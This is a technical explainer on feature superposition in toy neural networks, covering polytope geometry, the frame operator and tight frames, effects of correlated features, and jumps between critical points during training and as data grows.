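The Thomson solution for five charges is a triangular bipyramid, with three corners around the equator and one at each pole. It combines a triangle and a digon at right angles. Points occur together at dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, as one would expect if three features form a triangle and two form a digon. No cluster appears at 3/5, the dimensionality each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. The dimensionalities of the five features add up to the three dimensions available, since $3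 \times 2/3 + 2 \times 1/2 = 3$.

Elhage and colleagues think the blocks may form because features in different blocks cannot interfere with each other, which keeps false signals from adding up in one readout.

### How a pentagon filters interference

The pentagon is the smallest shape in the table with positive interference. For inputs with exactly one active feature, Chen and colleagues calculated its best parameters: an arrow length of 1.170 and a bias of −0.282. The squared length is 1.370, and the dot product of two neighbours is $1.370 \times \cos 72° = 0.423$. If feature 1 is active at value $x$, its own readout and those of its two neighbours are

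$$x'_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.370\,x - 0.282), \qquad x'_2 = x'_5 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.423\,x - 0.282).$$

The other two readouts receive a negative signal and stay at zero.

A neighbour's readout also stays at zero until $x$ exceeds $0.282/0.423 \approx 0.67$. At $x = 1$ the leak is 0.14, compared with 0.31 for arrows of length 1 without a bias. The squared leak, averaged over all values of $x$, falls by a factor of about 14. This factor and the remaining figures in this subsection are the author's calculations.

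The bias and the longer arrows distort the signal. The model outputs 0 for any value below 0.21, 0.40 for a value of 0.5, and 1.09 for a value of 1. The longer arrows exactly offset the bias only at a value of about 0.76.

Accepting some distortion of the signals in return for smaller leaks lowers the total loss. If dropping a feature and reading it as zero counts as a loss of 1, a pentagon with arrows of length 1 and no bias has a loss of 0.95. That is barely less than the loss of 1 for a cross of two digons, which leaves the fifth feature out. With the best length and bias, the pentagon's loss is 0.24, of which 0.17 comes from distorted signals and 0.07 from leaks.

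The filter works only when one feature is active at a time. Suppose features 1 and 3, which lie on either side of feature 2, are both active at 0.8. Each lowers the other's readout below zero, so neither appears in the output. Their leaks into feature 2 add up to 0.68, well above the cut-off, so the model outputs 0.40 for feature 2 even though it is absent.

The longer arrows also lower the averaged curve. If 15 such pentagons filled the 30 dimensions, the squared lengths of their 75 features would add up to about 103, and $D^*$ would be 0.29 instead of 0.40. Below the plateau at 1/2, $D^*$ therefore underestimates the space each feature gets.

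### The frame operator

The fractions in the table invite a general explanation. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, look for one in the matrix

$$F = WW^T = \sum_i W_i W_i^T,$$

known as the frame operator. The Gram matrix $W^TW$ has a row for every feature, while $F$ has a row for every hidden dimension. For a direction $u$ of length 1, $u^T F u$ is the sum of the squared projections of all features onto $u$. It measures how crowded that direction is, and for the direction of feature $i$ it is the denominator of $D_i$.

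Their worked example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form a digon at right angles to it:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac32 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac32 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

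This is the triangular bipyramid again. The first entry of $F$ is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + 1 = \tfrac32$, and the last is $1 + 1 = 2$. Every direction in the plane has a crowding of 3/2, and the third axis has a crowding of 2. Since the arrows have length 1, $D_i$ is the reciprocal of the crowding, which gives 2/3 for each hand-game feature and 1/2 for each coin feature.

With the features in this order, the Gram matrix also has two blocks, one for each group. Shuffling the feature labels hides the blocks but doesn't change $F$, because $F$ is a sum over all features. Rotating the hidden space changes the entries of $F$ but not its eigenvalues, which are 3/2 (twice) and 2. The eigenspaces, which are the subspaces belonging to each eigenvalue, are the plane for 3/2 and the third axis for 2.

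### Why full capacity confines a feature to one eigenspace

The main theorem assumes that capacity is saturated, meaning that the dimensionalities $D_i$ add up to exactly $m$. Take a feature whose direction may be spread over several eigenspaces, and let $q_e$ be the share of its squared length in the eigenspace with eigenvalue $\lambda_e$. Then

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_e q_e \lambda_e}, \qquad \text{and its leverage score is} \qquad \ell_i = \|W_i\|^2 \sum_e \frac{q_e}{\lambda_e}.$$

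The average of several reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average, with equality only if all the numbers are the same. So $D_i \leq \ell_i$, with equality only if the feature lies in a single eigenspace. The leverage scores add up to at most $m$, so if the $D_i$ add up to $m$, every $D_i$ must equal $\ell_i$, and each feature must lie in a single eigenspace.

The rest follows quickly. Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are at right angles, so features in different ones do not interfere. Within one eigenspace all directions are equally crowded, and mathematicians call such a set of vectors a tight frame. If $p$ features of equal length $\ell$ form a tight frame in $d$ dimensions, their squared lengths add up to $\lambda d$, so $\lambda = p\,\ell^2/d$ and

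$$D_i = \frac{\ell^2}{\lambda} = \frac{d}{p}.$$

Every nonzero fraction in the table has this form, where $p$ is a number of features, not the density. The tight frames are the non-interfering blocks that Scherlis and colleagues had already derived in 2022.

Features that form a tight frame can still take different shapes. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of the cube and the square antiprism, which both spread eight features evenly over three dimensions. To tell shapes apart, they use association schemes, a tool from combinatorics that sorts pairs of corners into kinds. A tetrahedron has only one kind of pair, while a pentagon has two, neighbours and non-neighbours. Each scheme has its own set of subspaces, and a block of features fits the scheme exactly when the eigenspaces of the block's Gram matrix match those subspaces. For the triangle, the Gram matrix sends $(1, 1, 1)$ to zero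 and multiplies every vector perpendicular to it by 3/2.

The Gram matrix is indispensable here because reversing an arrow leaves $W_iW_i^T$, and therefore $F$, unchanged. If "heads" and "tails" pointed in the same direction, $F$ and every $D_i$ would not change, although the model could no longer distinguish the two. The same problem arises with simplices. Ivanov and colleagues write that a tight frame of $d + 1$ features in $d$ dimensions must be a simplex, but arrows at 0, 60 and 120 degrees are a counterexample. They form a tight frame with a $D_i$ of 2/3, but they are a triangle with one arrow reversed, with positive interference. The full criterion excludes them because their Gram matrix does not send $(1, 1, 1)$ to zero.

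### What the theory assumes

Saturation is an empirical observation. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 equally important and equally sparse features, 16 to 512 hidden dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. In all of them, the feature dimensionalities added up to approximately $m$, the number of hidden dimensions. The sum fell slightly short at high sparsity, where some features were spread over several eigenspaces.

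Approximate saturation is a much weaker condition than exact saturation. If a feature has half of its squared length in an eigenspace with eigenvalue 3/2 and half in one with eigenvalue 2, its $D_i$ is only 2 per cent below its leverage score. A model could therefore come within 2 per cent of saturation with every feature split in this way. The dimensionalities of 1,024 random arrows also add up to about 99 per cent of the maximum in 16 dimensions, but only about 67 per cent in 512 dimensions (author's calculations), so near-saturation is much more informative in the wider models. For the approximate case, Ivanov and colleagues show that features that fall far short of their leverage scores can together account for only a small part of the total leverage.

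Not every toy model comes close to saturation. In the audit's model with 160 features in 20 dimensions, the dimensionalities add up to only about 13.

Even exact saturation does not explain why the shapes are so small. On the plateau at 1/2, all 30 digons have the same eigenvalue, 2, so their eigenspace is the entire hidden space. The theorem then implies only that 60 features are spread evenly over 30 dimensions, which is also true of many arrangements with no digons. The preference for digons comes from the ReLU and the data, which enter the theorem only through the assumption of saturation. Ivanov and colleagues offer a separate analysis of training to explain why the shapes persist. Chen and colleagues proved that, in two hidden dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss.

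### How general the shapes are

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly specific to their model.

Later work supports that suspicion for the detailed list of shapes. Under Scherlis and colleagues' quadratic objective, features tend to form one large block, which can saturate capacity just as well as many small polytopes and also satisfies Ivanov and colleagues' theorem. Shi and colleagues report that correlated features can form clusters and cycles instead.

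The bound on total capacity is a property of matrices and holds for any $W$. Features divide into tight frames whenever a weight matrix saturates that bound. Ivanov and colleagues have checked saturation only in toy models, and they note that nobody has directly measured whether features in larger networks keep to single eigenspaces. The pentagons and antiprisms are less general because they depend on a ReLU readout, features that are never negative, a loss that requires the model to reconstruct each feature separately, and, in this experiment, features that are all alike.

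## Jumps caused by changing one feature or by correlations

In real data, some features occur far more often than others, and many tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested both effects in models small enough to visualize, first by changing the density of a single feature and then by introducing correlations between features.

### Stretching a pentagon until it collapses

Five equally important features with a density of 0.05 form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues varied the density of one feature and kept the other four at 0.05.

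If the feature becomes denser, the other arrows move away from it, giving it more room. If it becomes sparser, they move closer. Both changes are gradual, and the arrangement remains a pentagon, though a lopsided one. But once the feature is about 2.5 times sparser than the others, the pentagon collapses. The other four features form two digons at right angles, and the length of the sparse feature's arrow drops to zero.

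The reason is that the two arrangements respond differently to the density of the fifth feature, $q$. In the two-digon arrangement, the model misses the fifth feature every time it is active. With the density of the other four at $p$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{digons}} = \frac{q}{3} - \frac{q^2}{4} + \frac{2p^2}{3},$$

which falls almost in proportion to $q$. The pentagon's loss comes mostly from the other four features, which distort and interfere with one another however rare the fifth one is. Making the fifth feature rarer therefore lowers the pentagon's loss only slightly.

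| Density of the fifth feature | Loss of the pentagon | Loss of the two digons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0090 | 0.0177 |
| 0.025 | 0.0076 | 0.0098 |
| 0.02 | 0.0074 | 0.0082 |
| 0.01 | 0.0068 | 0.0050 |

The author's estimates assume a rigid, regular pentagon with the arrow length and bias that Chen and colleagues calculated. The estimated crossing is at a density of about 0.017, where the fifth feature is three times sparser than the others. This agrees only roughly with the trained models. A pentagon that can stretch has a slightly lower loss, so it should persist to a somewhat lower density.

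Elhage and colleagues could observe the crossing directly because training often ended in the worse shape. Gradient descent, the standard training method, has trouble moving from one shape to the other, so some runs ended in a pentagon where two digons would have been better, and others did the reverse. When they plotted the final loss of every run, the runs fell on two curves, one for each shape, which crossed where the best shape changed. If they had plotted only the best run at each density, they would have seen a single curve with a kink.

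While the pentagon stretches, a small change in density produces a small change in every angle. At the crossing, the best solution switches to a different minimum of the loss, and the angles between the four surviving features change abruptly, even though the data for those features have not changed. Each of them interfered with all the other features in the pentagon, but interferes with only one after the collapse.

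Elhage and colleagues report the same pattern of stretching and snapping for features that differ in importance. Density and importance affect different parts of the loss, however. On inputs with one active feature, the density of feature $i$ multiplies the errors that occur when $i$ is active, including the false signals it causes in other features' readouts. Its importance multiplies the errors in its own readout, including the false signals caused by other features.

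Guo and colleagues found an effect similar to the stretching in models with 10,000 features whose densities followed a power law. The more frequent features took up more dimensions and received less interference. They therefore needed less filtering, so their arrows were shorter and their biases less negative. As the researchers widened the hidden layer, the rarest features were the last to gain much length, much as the pentagon loses the corner for its rarest feature.

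### Features that occur together and features that never do

Elhage and colleagues defined two kinds of linked features. In a correlated set, a single random draw decides whether all the features are zero or all are active. When they are active, their values are still independent, so one may be 0.9 and another 0.2. An image classifier's features for animal fur, ears and eyes might form such a set. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature can be active at a time.

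A digon makes errors only when both of its features are active, so its loss depends on how often they are active together, as Guo and colleagues' formula shows. The author's calculation below compares three ways of storing two equally important features, each of density $p$, in one dimension. "Merge" is McGrath's "confused feature" solution, in which both outputs are the average of the two features.

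| The two features are | Drop one | Digon | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | $p^2/3$ | $p/3 - p^2/4$ |
| always active together | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | $p/3$ | $p/12$ |
| never active together | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | 0 | $p/3$ |

The digon is perfect at any density when two features are never active together, but it is the worst of the three options when they are always active together, with four times the loss of merging them. If a second dimension is free, placing two correlated features at right angles reduces their loss to zero.

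The trained models match this. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with two hidden dimensions on two correlated pairs of features. The four feature arrows formed a cross, with the features in each correlated pair at right angles. Each digon therefore joined features from different pairs, which are active together only by chance. When the pairs were anticorrelated instead, the two features in each pair pointed in opposite directions.

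In a plane, three correlated pairs of features can't stay well apart if the two features in each pair are at right angles. The six features instead formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. Six independent features do not form such a hexagon. Elhage and colleagues summarise these results as an order of preference for correlated features: at right angles if possible, otherwise as close together as possible, and merged if there is too little space for both.

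The preference for right angles also appeared in a larger model, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Twenty feature directions cannot all be perpendicular in ten dimensions, but those within each set nearly were. On inputs where only one set is active, the model behaves almost as if it had no superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggest that, if real networks have the same structure, researchers could safely use methods such as principal component analysis on those inputs.

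Correlated inputs also make the angles between particular features more consistent across training runs, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found.

### How three pairs merge

Elhage and colleagues then varied the density of the three correlated pairs in two dimensions. They give the following approximate ranges:

| Density | Arrangement |
|---|---|
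| below 0.05 | hexagon, no pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | one pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | all three pairs merged |
| above 0.5 | close to ordinary principal component analysis |

When a pair of features with values $a$ and $b$ merges, the model stores only the pair's first principal component, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and discards the second, $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. On the densest data, the solution is equivalent to principal component analysis of all six features, so the ReLU no longer gives the model any advantage over a linear model.

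A rough calculation by the author shows why the hexagon needs sparse data. It compares a regular hexagon, with a squared arrow length of 0.8 and a bias of −0.1, to three merged pairs 120 degrees apart. When one pair is active, the squared error averages about 0.04 for the hexagon and 0.08 for the merged pairs, because the hexagon retains some information about the difference between $a$ and $b$. When two pairs are active, it averages about 0.52 for the hexagon and 0.43 for the merged pairs. Higher density therefore favours merging, because it makes inputs with two active pairs more common.

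The three pairs have identical statistics, yet over part of the range the model merges only one of them, so which pair merges first must depend on the random starting weights. It is less clear whether each merger is a jump in the same sense as the pentagon's collapse. The arrangements differ from one density range to the next, but Elhage and colleagues show crossing loss curves only for the pentagon.

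A merged pair loses only the difference between its two features' values. If $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, both readouts give 0.5, as they do if the values are swapped. No decoder can distinguish these two inputs, because their hidden activations are identical. The hidden activations still encode whether the pair is active and the average of its two values. For sparse features, this information explains about seven eighths of each feature's variance (author's calculation).

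The usual measures of geometry can miss this loss. Each arrow in a merged pair has a length of about 0.71, so by length alone the model still represents both features. In one dimension, $D_i$ is 1/2 for both a merged pair and a digon. Only the dot product distinguishes the two, at +1/2 for the merged pair and −1 for the digon. Shi and colleagues note that a feature-extraction method that looks for a separate direction for every correlated property may treat merging as a failure.

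### When interference helps

In a merged pair, interference contributes part of each feature's reconstruction. The readout of $a$ is $a/2 + b/2$, where the second term is interference from $b$. If $a$ and $b$ always had the same value, this readout would be exact. Elhage and colleagues' pairs lose information because the two features in each pair vary independently.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same toy model as before, so the true features are known, but takes the correlations between features from real text. The features represent the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words such as prepositions. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and each feature is 1 if its word occurs there and 0 if it does not.

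Their explanation starts with a linear model. Its best $W^TW$ projects the data onto the $m$ principal components with the largest variance. If the data vary only within those $m$ dimensions, the projection reproduces every input exactly (after subtracting the averages), and the interference in readout $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j = (1 - \|W_i\|^2)\,x_i.$$

The other features supply exactly the part of the signal that the shortened vector leaves out. Real text doesn't fit into so few dimensions, but a limited number of components capture much of its variance. The remaining variance produces errors, and a ReLU and a negative bias can remove some of them. Prieto and colleagues use the term "linear superposition" for the case where a linear readout is good enough.

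This way of storing features also needs smaller weights. If the model relies on the ReLU to filter interference, each represented feature needs an arrow of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about $n$, compared with only $m$ for a projection. Weight decay and a narrow hidden layer therefore favour arrangements in which interference helps.

With 200 hidden dimensions, the arrows formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports, quite unlike a set of small polytopes. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because January occurs more often near February and December than near August. A linear readout explained 98 per cent of the variance of the month features, compared with half for a digon of independent features.

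Other words rely on both mechanisms. If "Christmas" is the only active word, the model outputs 0.2 for it instead of 1. In 81 per cent of the validation samples that contain "Christmas", interference from words such as "December" improves the reconstruction. When those words appear without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal. "Beatles" depends on its context even more. The model barely reconstructs it in isolation but explains more than half of its variance in real text.

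Even words that the model represents poorly, with less than 30 per cent of their variance explained, lie close to related words. For example, the model can place a rare scientific term among other scientific terms but fail to detect whether that particular term is present.

Circles can form without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using data in which no numbers are correlated. Circles appeared because the network uses sines and cosines for the calculation. When the researchers kept only the directions for those sines and cosines, accuracy was still 94 per cent, and when they removed those directions, it fell to 3 per cent.

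### Does the circle jump to digons?

A smaller experiment with twelve artificial "months" comes closest to showing a change of shape. For each input, the researchers picked a point on the calendar circle and made nearby months more likely to be active. They then varied the number of hidden dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model arranged the months in a circle, as a linear model would. From six to ten dimensions, it formed digons. With twelve, every month had its own dimension.

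Six is also the smallest number of dimensions in which six digons can hold all twelve features. With fewer dimensions, a model can keep all twelve only if they overlap in other ways, and the circle makes that overlap useful. The switch resembles the pentagon's collapse, but the number of dimensions changes only in whole steps, so we cannot follow the two loss curves continuously to a crossing point. Prieto and colleagues do not compare the losses of the two shapes or describe the switch as a phase change.

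In the models trained on text, different groups of words change at different widths. With more dimensions, the arrows for the months became nearly perpendicular while the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered structure. This fits Elhage and colleagues' order of preference, in which correlated features overlap when dimensions are scarce and become perpendicular when there are enough. It is evidence that features reorganise gradually, one group at a time, and Prieto and colleagues report no abrupt change in the model as a whole.

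## Jumps between shapes during training

The jumps described so far came from comparing finished models trained on different data. A single model can also jump from one shape to another while training on unchanging data.

### Features that swap places

Elhage and colleagues first noticed such jumps in models with many features of equal importance and equal sparsity. In one model where every feature ended up in a digon, they plotted each feature's dimensionality $D_i$ during training. Some features jumped between different values of $D_i$ and swapped places with others before they all settled at 1/2. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

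The limit on total dimensionality helps explain the swapping. The $D_i$ sum to at most $m$, so once a model uses nearly all of its dimensions, one feature can gain dimensionality only if others lose some.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models are made up of many small jumps like these. They base this on a plot of one model that they selected.

### Six features on the way to an octahedron

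Elhage and colleagues trained a model on six features in two correlated sets of three. The model had only three hidden dimensions, so we can see the feature vectors move during training. Training went through distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve and each matching a simple geometric change.

The model first learned a linear solution like the one principal component analysis gives. The data make this likely because the average of a correlated set of sparse features has about ten times the variance of any difference between its members (author's calculation). A model therefore reduces its loss most at first by learning only whether each set is active. The vectors for the individual features split apart later.

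The run ended in an octahedron, which consists of three digons at right angles. Each digon joined features from different sets, so the three features within a set were perpendicular to one another.

In some runs, the third stage moved the features directly into an antiprism, and in others it arranged them in antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues presume that this depends on which shape the features are closest to when the second stage ends. Both routes can still lead to the same shape, because an octahedron is itself an antiprism, with two parallel triangles, one turned by 60 degrees relative to the other.

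### A loss one can write down

To explain why training pauses at particular shapes, Chen and colleagues simplified the data until the loss had an exact formula. Each input has exactly one active feature, chosen at random, with a value drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. This is the limit of very sparse data, leaving aside empty inputs. The loss is then

$$L = \frac{1}{3n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i,$$

where $H_i$ collects the errors in readout $i$. Write $a_i$ for the squared length $\|W_i\|^2$ and $c_{ij}$ for the dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$. For a bias that is zero or negative, and a readout that still responds to its own feature,

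$$H_i = \Big(1 - a_i - \tfrac{3}{2}b_i\Big)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}b_i^2 + \frac{(1+a_i)\,b_i^3}{a_i^2} + \sum_j \frac{(c_{ij} + b_i)^3}{c_{ij}}.$$

The terms before the sum measure how badly the model reconstructs feature $i$. The sum measures false signals from the other features $j$, and includes only those for which $c_{ij}$ exceeds $-b_i$. A false signal passes through the ReLU only when the value of feature $j$ exceeds $-b_i/c_{ij}$. Squaring the signal and integrating from $-b_i/c_{ij}$ to 1 gives a third of the term in the sum.

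A readout that always outputs zero has $H_i = 1$. If the model drops a feature but gives it a positive bias, the readout always outputs the constant $b_i$, and $H_i = 1 - 3b_i + 3n\,b_i^2$. This is lowest when $b_i = 1/(2n)$, the feature's average value on these data, where $H_i = 1 - 3/(4n)$.

The formula makes it easy to calculate a shape's loss. For six features in two dimensions, a pentagon with the best arrow length and bias has $H_i = 0.047$ for each of its five corners and $H_i = 1$ for the feature it leaves out, so $L = (5 \times 0.047 + 1)/18 = 0.069$.

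### Where training comes to rest

Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so it nearly stops wherever the gradient is close to zero. A point with zero gradient, called a critical point, may be a minimum or a saddle. From a saddle, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

The regular polygons are critical points largely because of their symmetry. Each corner has the same neighbours on its left as on its right, so the sideways pushes cancel. That leaves only the arrow length and the bias, and for each polygon Chen and colleagues found the pair of values at which those stop changing too:

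| Shape | Arrow length | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 1 | 0 |
| 5-gon | 1.170 | −0.282 |
| 6-gon | 1.321 | −0.618 |
| 7-gon | 1.448 | −0.967 |

The 4-gon is the cross of two digons from the earlier experiments.

When training leaves a critical point, the loss can stay flat for a long time and then fall suddenly, even if nothing about the training changes. The smallest case shows why (author's calculation). Two features share one dimension, with $W = [1, -w]$, no bias and one active feature at a time. The only error is in the second feature, and the loss is proportional to $(1 - w^2)^2$. The gradient is zero at $w = 0$ and proportional to $w$ when $w$ is small, so $w$ grows exponentially at first. While $w$ grows from 0.001 to 0.1, the loss falls by only 2 per cent. It then takes only two thirds as long for $w$ to reach 0.9, where the loss is 96 per cent below its original value.

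Chen and colleagues define a dynamical transition as a training run moving from near one critical point to near another, with no other critical point in between. The loss often plateaus while the run is near a critical point. Researchers who study linear networks call similar behaviour "saddle-to-saddle" dynamics, in which training passes a series of saddles, each with lower loss than the last.

### Polygons with unusual biases

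In a standard $k$-gon, $k$ features sit at the corners of a regular polygon, with equal lengths and equal biases. The remaining features have arrows of length zero and negative biases, so their readouts always output zero.

Two kinds of variant matter for the training runs. In one, some of the left-out features have the positive bias $1/(2n)$, so the model outputs their average value. In the other, which Chen and colleagues have seen only for 4-gons, some corners have biases so negative that their readouts never respond. Such a corner can still have an arrow, in which case the hidden activations encode its feature but the model never outputs it.

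Chen and colleagues label each shape with a plus for each left-out feature with a positive bias and a minus for each silent corner. A $4^{++-}$-gon is a 4-gon with one silent corner and two left-out features for which the model outputs the average value. They list 18 families of critical points for six features and two dimensions.

### The observed chains

The first experiments used six features, two dimensions and a training set of 1,000 examples. Each run started from a 4-gon, with random noise (standard deviation 0.01) added to the weights, and lasted 4,500 passes through the data in batches of 20. The second set had 400 runs of 5,000 passes each, starting from weights sampled from a Bayesian posterior (a probability distribution over weights) based on 100 examples.

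In both sets, the runs lingered at loss values that matched those of the listed critical points. The table gives the chains Chen and colleagues observed. The author worked out the counts from their labels and calculated the 4-gon losses from the formula above.

| Chain | Working corners | Left-out features with a positive bias | Silent readouts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4^{++---} \to 4^{+--} \to 4^{-}$ | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.264, 0.215, 0.167 |
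| $4^{+---} \to 4^{--}$ | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 4, 4 | 0.271, 0.222 |
| $4^{++--} \to 4^{+-} \to 4$ | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.208, 0.160, 0.111 |
| $4^{++-} \to 4^{+} \to 5 \to 5^{+}$ | 3, 4, 5, 5 | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.153, 0.104, 0.069, 0.062 |

The loss falls at every step, while the estimated local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity, rises.

Except in the last step, the number of silent readouts stays the same within each chain. All the other jumps each turn one left-out feature with a positive bias into a working corner. The ReLU can explain this, because a readout that outputs zero on every input passes back no gradient, so training cannot revive it. A readout with a positive bias is active, so its errors can move its arrow. The chains also end differently for this reason. A run that starts with three silent readouts gets no further than three working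 corners, even though the plane has room for more.

### One chain, feature by feature

The longest chain shows how a jump affects features that the model already represents. The labels give only the number of features in each state, so the numbering here is the author's simplest reading of them.

In the $4^{++-}$-gon, features 1 and 3 form a digon. Feature 2 is the only feature read out along the second axis, because the model always outputs zero for feature 4, at the opposite corner. Features 5 and 6 have no arrows, and the model outputs the constant 1/12 for each.

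At the first jump, feature 5 gains an arrow pointing opposite feature 2's, and its bias falls from 1/12 to 0. Features 1, 2 and 3 keep their lengths, biases and angles to one another. Their readouts stay perfect because the only new interference is negative, and the ReLU removes it. The loss drops from 0.153 to 0.104, entirely from lower error on feature 5.

The second jump, to the pentagon, is different. Feature 6 gets an arrow, and the other four working features all have to make room:

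- Their angles change from 90 and 180 degrees to 72 and 144 degrees.
- Their arrows lengthen from 1 to 1.17.
- Their biases fall from 0 to −0.28.
- Each now has two neighbours that send it false signals, where before it had none.

The readouts of the four old features get slightly worse, with $H_i$ rising from 0 to 0.047 for each. The new feature's $H_i$ falls from 0.875 to 0.047, which more than offsets these increases, and the loss drops to 0.069. The four old features are represented both before and after the jump, but each one's partners and readout change.

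At the third jump, the bias of feature 4 goes from negative to 1/12, so the model outputs the feature's average instead of zero. The loss falls by another 0.007, even though no arrow has to move. A sudden drop in the loss therefore doesn't prove that the feature geometry has changed.

### Why a new arrow grows in some places and not in others

The formula for the loss also indicates when a left-out feature can get started. Suppose feature $i$ has a positive bias $b$ and grows a short arrow of length $\ell$ in the direction $u$. As long as its readout remains positive on all inputs and the other arrows add up to zero, its error changes by

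$$\Delta H_i \approx \big(u^T F u - 2 + 3b\big)\,\ell^2.$$

Here $u^TFu$ is the crowding of the direction, measured with the frame operator $F = WW^T$. The −2 is the benefit of starting to reconstruct the feature. With six features, $3b$ is 1/4. The author's calculation gives three cases:

| Where the new arrow grows | Crowding | Change in $H_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Towards an empty corner of a 4-gon | 1 | $-0.75\,\ell^2$ |
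| Anywhere in a complete 4-gon | 2 | $+0.25\,\ell^2$ |
| Anywhere in a pentagon | 3.42 | $+1.67\,\ell^2$ |

The first case assumes that the silent corner's arrow is short. Lengthening it then lowers the loss from the start. The remaining arrows also no longer balance, which adds a push towards the empty corner. This fits the many jumps in which a 4-gon gains a working corner.

In a complete 4-gon, the benefit of adding a new feature and the crowding it causes cancel, which leaves a slight rise in that feature's own error. The new arrow also produces false signals at the corners it points towards. While the biases at those corners stay at 0, these signals add $\ell^2$ to the other errors, whatever direction the arrow points, so the total rise is about $1.25\,\ell^2$. Some runs still went from the $4^{+}$-gon to the pentagon. The estimate holds only for very short arrows, so the barrier may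 be low, and the random choice of batches could have carried these runs over it.

Adding a sixth arrow to a pentagon raises the loss more steeply, by $1.67\,\ell^2$, even though the pentagon's negative biases filter out the arrow's false signals while it is short. No run reached the hexagon, although its loss of 0.048 is lower than any pentagon's.

### Why symmetric shapes persist

Ivanov and colleagues approach the end states from another side, through the Gram matrix $M = W^TW$. They study gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Let $\Phi$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $M$, plus its transpose. Then

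$$\dot M = -(M\Phi + \Phi M),$$

where the dot means the rate of change. The orientation of the hidden space has dropped out, so the equation describes only changes that affect the model's behaviour.

Each entry of $\Phi$ averages the product of one readout's error and one feature's value over the inputs on which that readout is active. The diagonal entries correspond to feature benefit and the off-diagonal entries to interference.

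The equation separates two kinds of change. One is in the eigenvalues of $M$, which measure how crowded each eigenspace is. If $\bar\phi_e$ is the average of $\Phi$ over eigenspace $e$, its eigenvalue changes as

$$\dot\lambda_e = -2\lambda_e\,\bar\phi_e.$$

The rate is proportional to $\lambda_e$, so small eigenvalues grow slowly at first, much like $w$ in the two-feature example. The other kind of change moves features from one eigenspace to another, and happens only if $\Phi$ mixes the two. It stops if $\Phi$ commutes with the projection onto every eigenspace.

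A regular pentagon of equally sparse, equally important features meets that condition. Its Gram matrix has three distinct values: one on the diagonal, one for neighbouring features and one for non-neighbours. Because the loss is symmetric in the five features, $\Phi$ has the same pattern, and any two matrices with this pattern commute. The same argument applies to the other symmetric tight frames.

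This proves only that the division into eigenspaces is fixed. The eigenvalues can still change, so a pentagon whose arrows are too short will grow and remain a pentagon. A fixed point can also be unstable, like a ball balanced on a hilltop, and Ivanov and colleagues only hypothesise that the shapes withstand small disturbances under gradient descent. The 4-gon is also a symmetric tight frame, yet some runs moved from it to a pentagon.

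### How much depends on the start

The critical points depend only on the loss function, but the starting weights determine which ones a run visits. Chen and colleagues started from a 4-gon to make transitions easier to see, since this encourages a run to reach high-loss critical points within a few steps.

Only seven of the runs from 30 random seeds had a transition. Three went from a $4^{+}$-gon to a pentagon. The other four stayed within the 4-gon family, and two of them ended with some corners still silent.

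The 400 runs from posterior samples are better evidence that the plateaus are general, because they paused at the predicted loss values without being started at a chosen polygon. But a posterior based on 100 examples already gives more probability to some regions of weights than others, including high-loss variants of the 4-gon. Neither set of runs started from the small random weights normally used in training, so the experiments show where a run can pause but not how often an ordinary run does.

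## Jumps as the number of training examples grows

A Bayesian posterior gives every possible set of weights a probability based on the data, whereas a training run follows a single path through the weights on a fixed training set. As the number of training examples $N$ grows, most of the posterior's probability can move from weights that form one shape to weights that form another. Chen and colleagues call this a Bayesian phase transition, and they predicted and observed one in the toy model.

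### From probability to volume

The posterior combines how well the weights fit the data with a prior $\varphi(w)$, which says how plausible the weights are before any data. If $L_N(w)$ is the average loss on the training examples, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-N L_N(w)}\varphi(w)$. To compare two shapes, one adds up this quantity over a region of weights around each of them. The negative logarithm of the total is the local free energy:

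$$F = -\log \int_{\text{region}} e^{-N L_N(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

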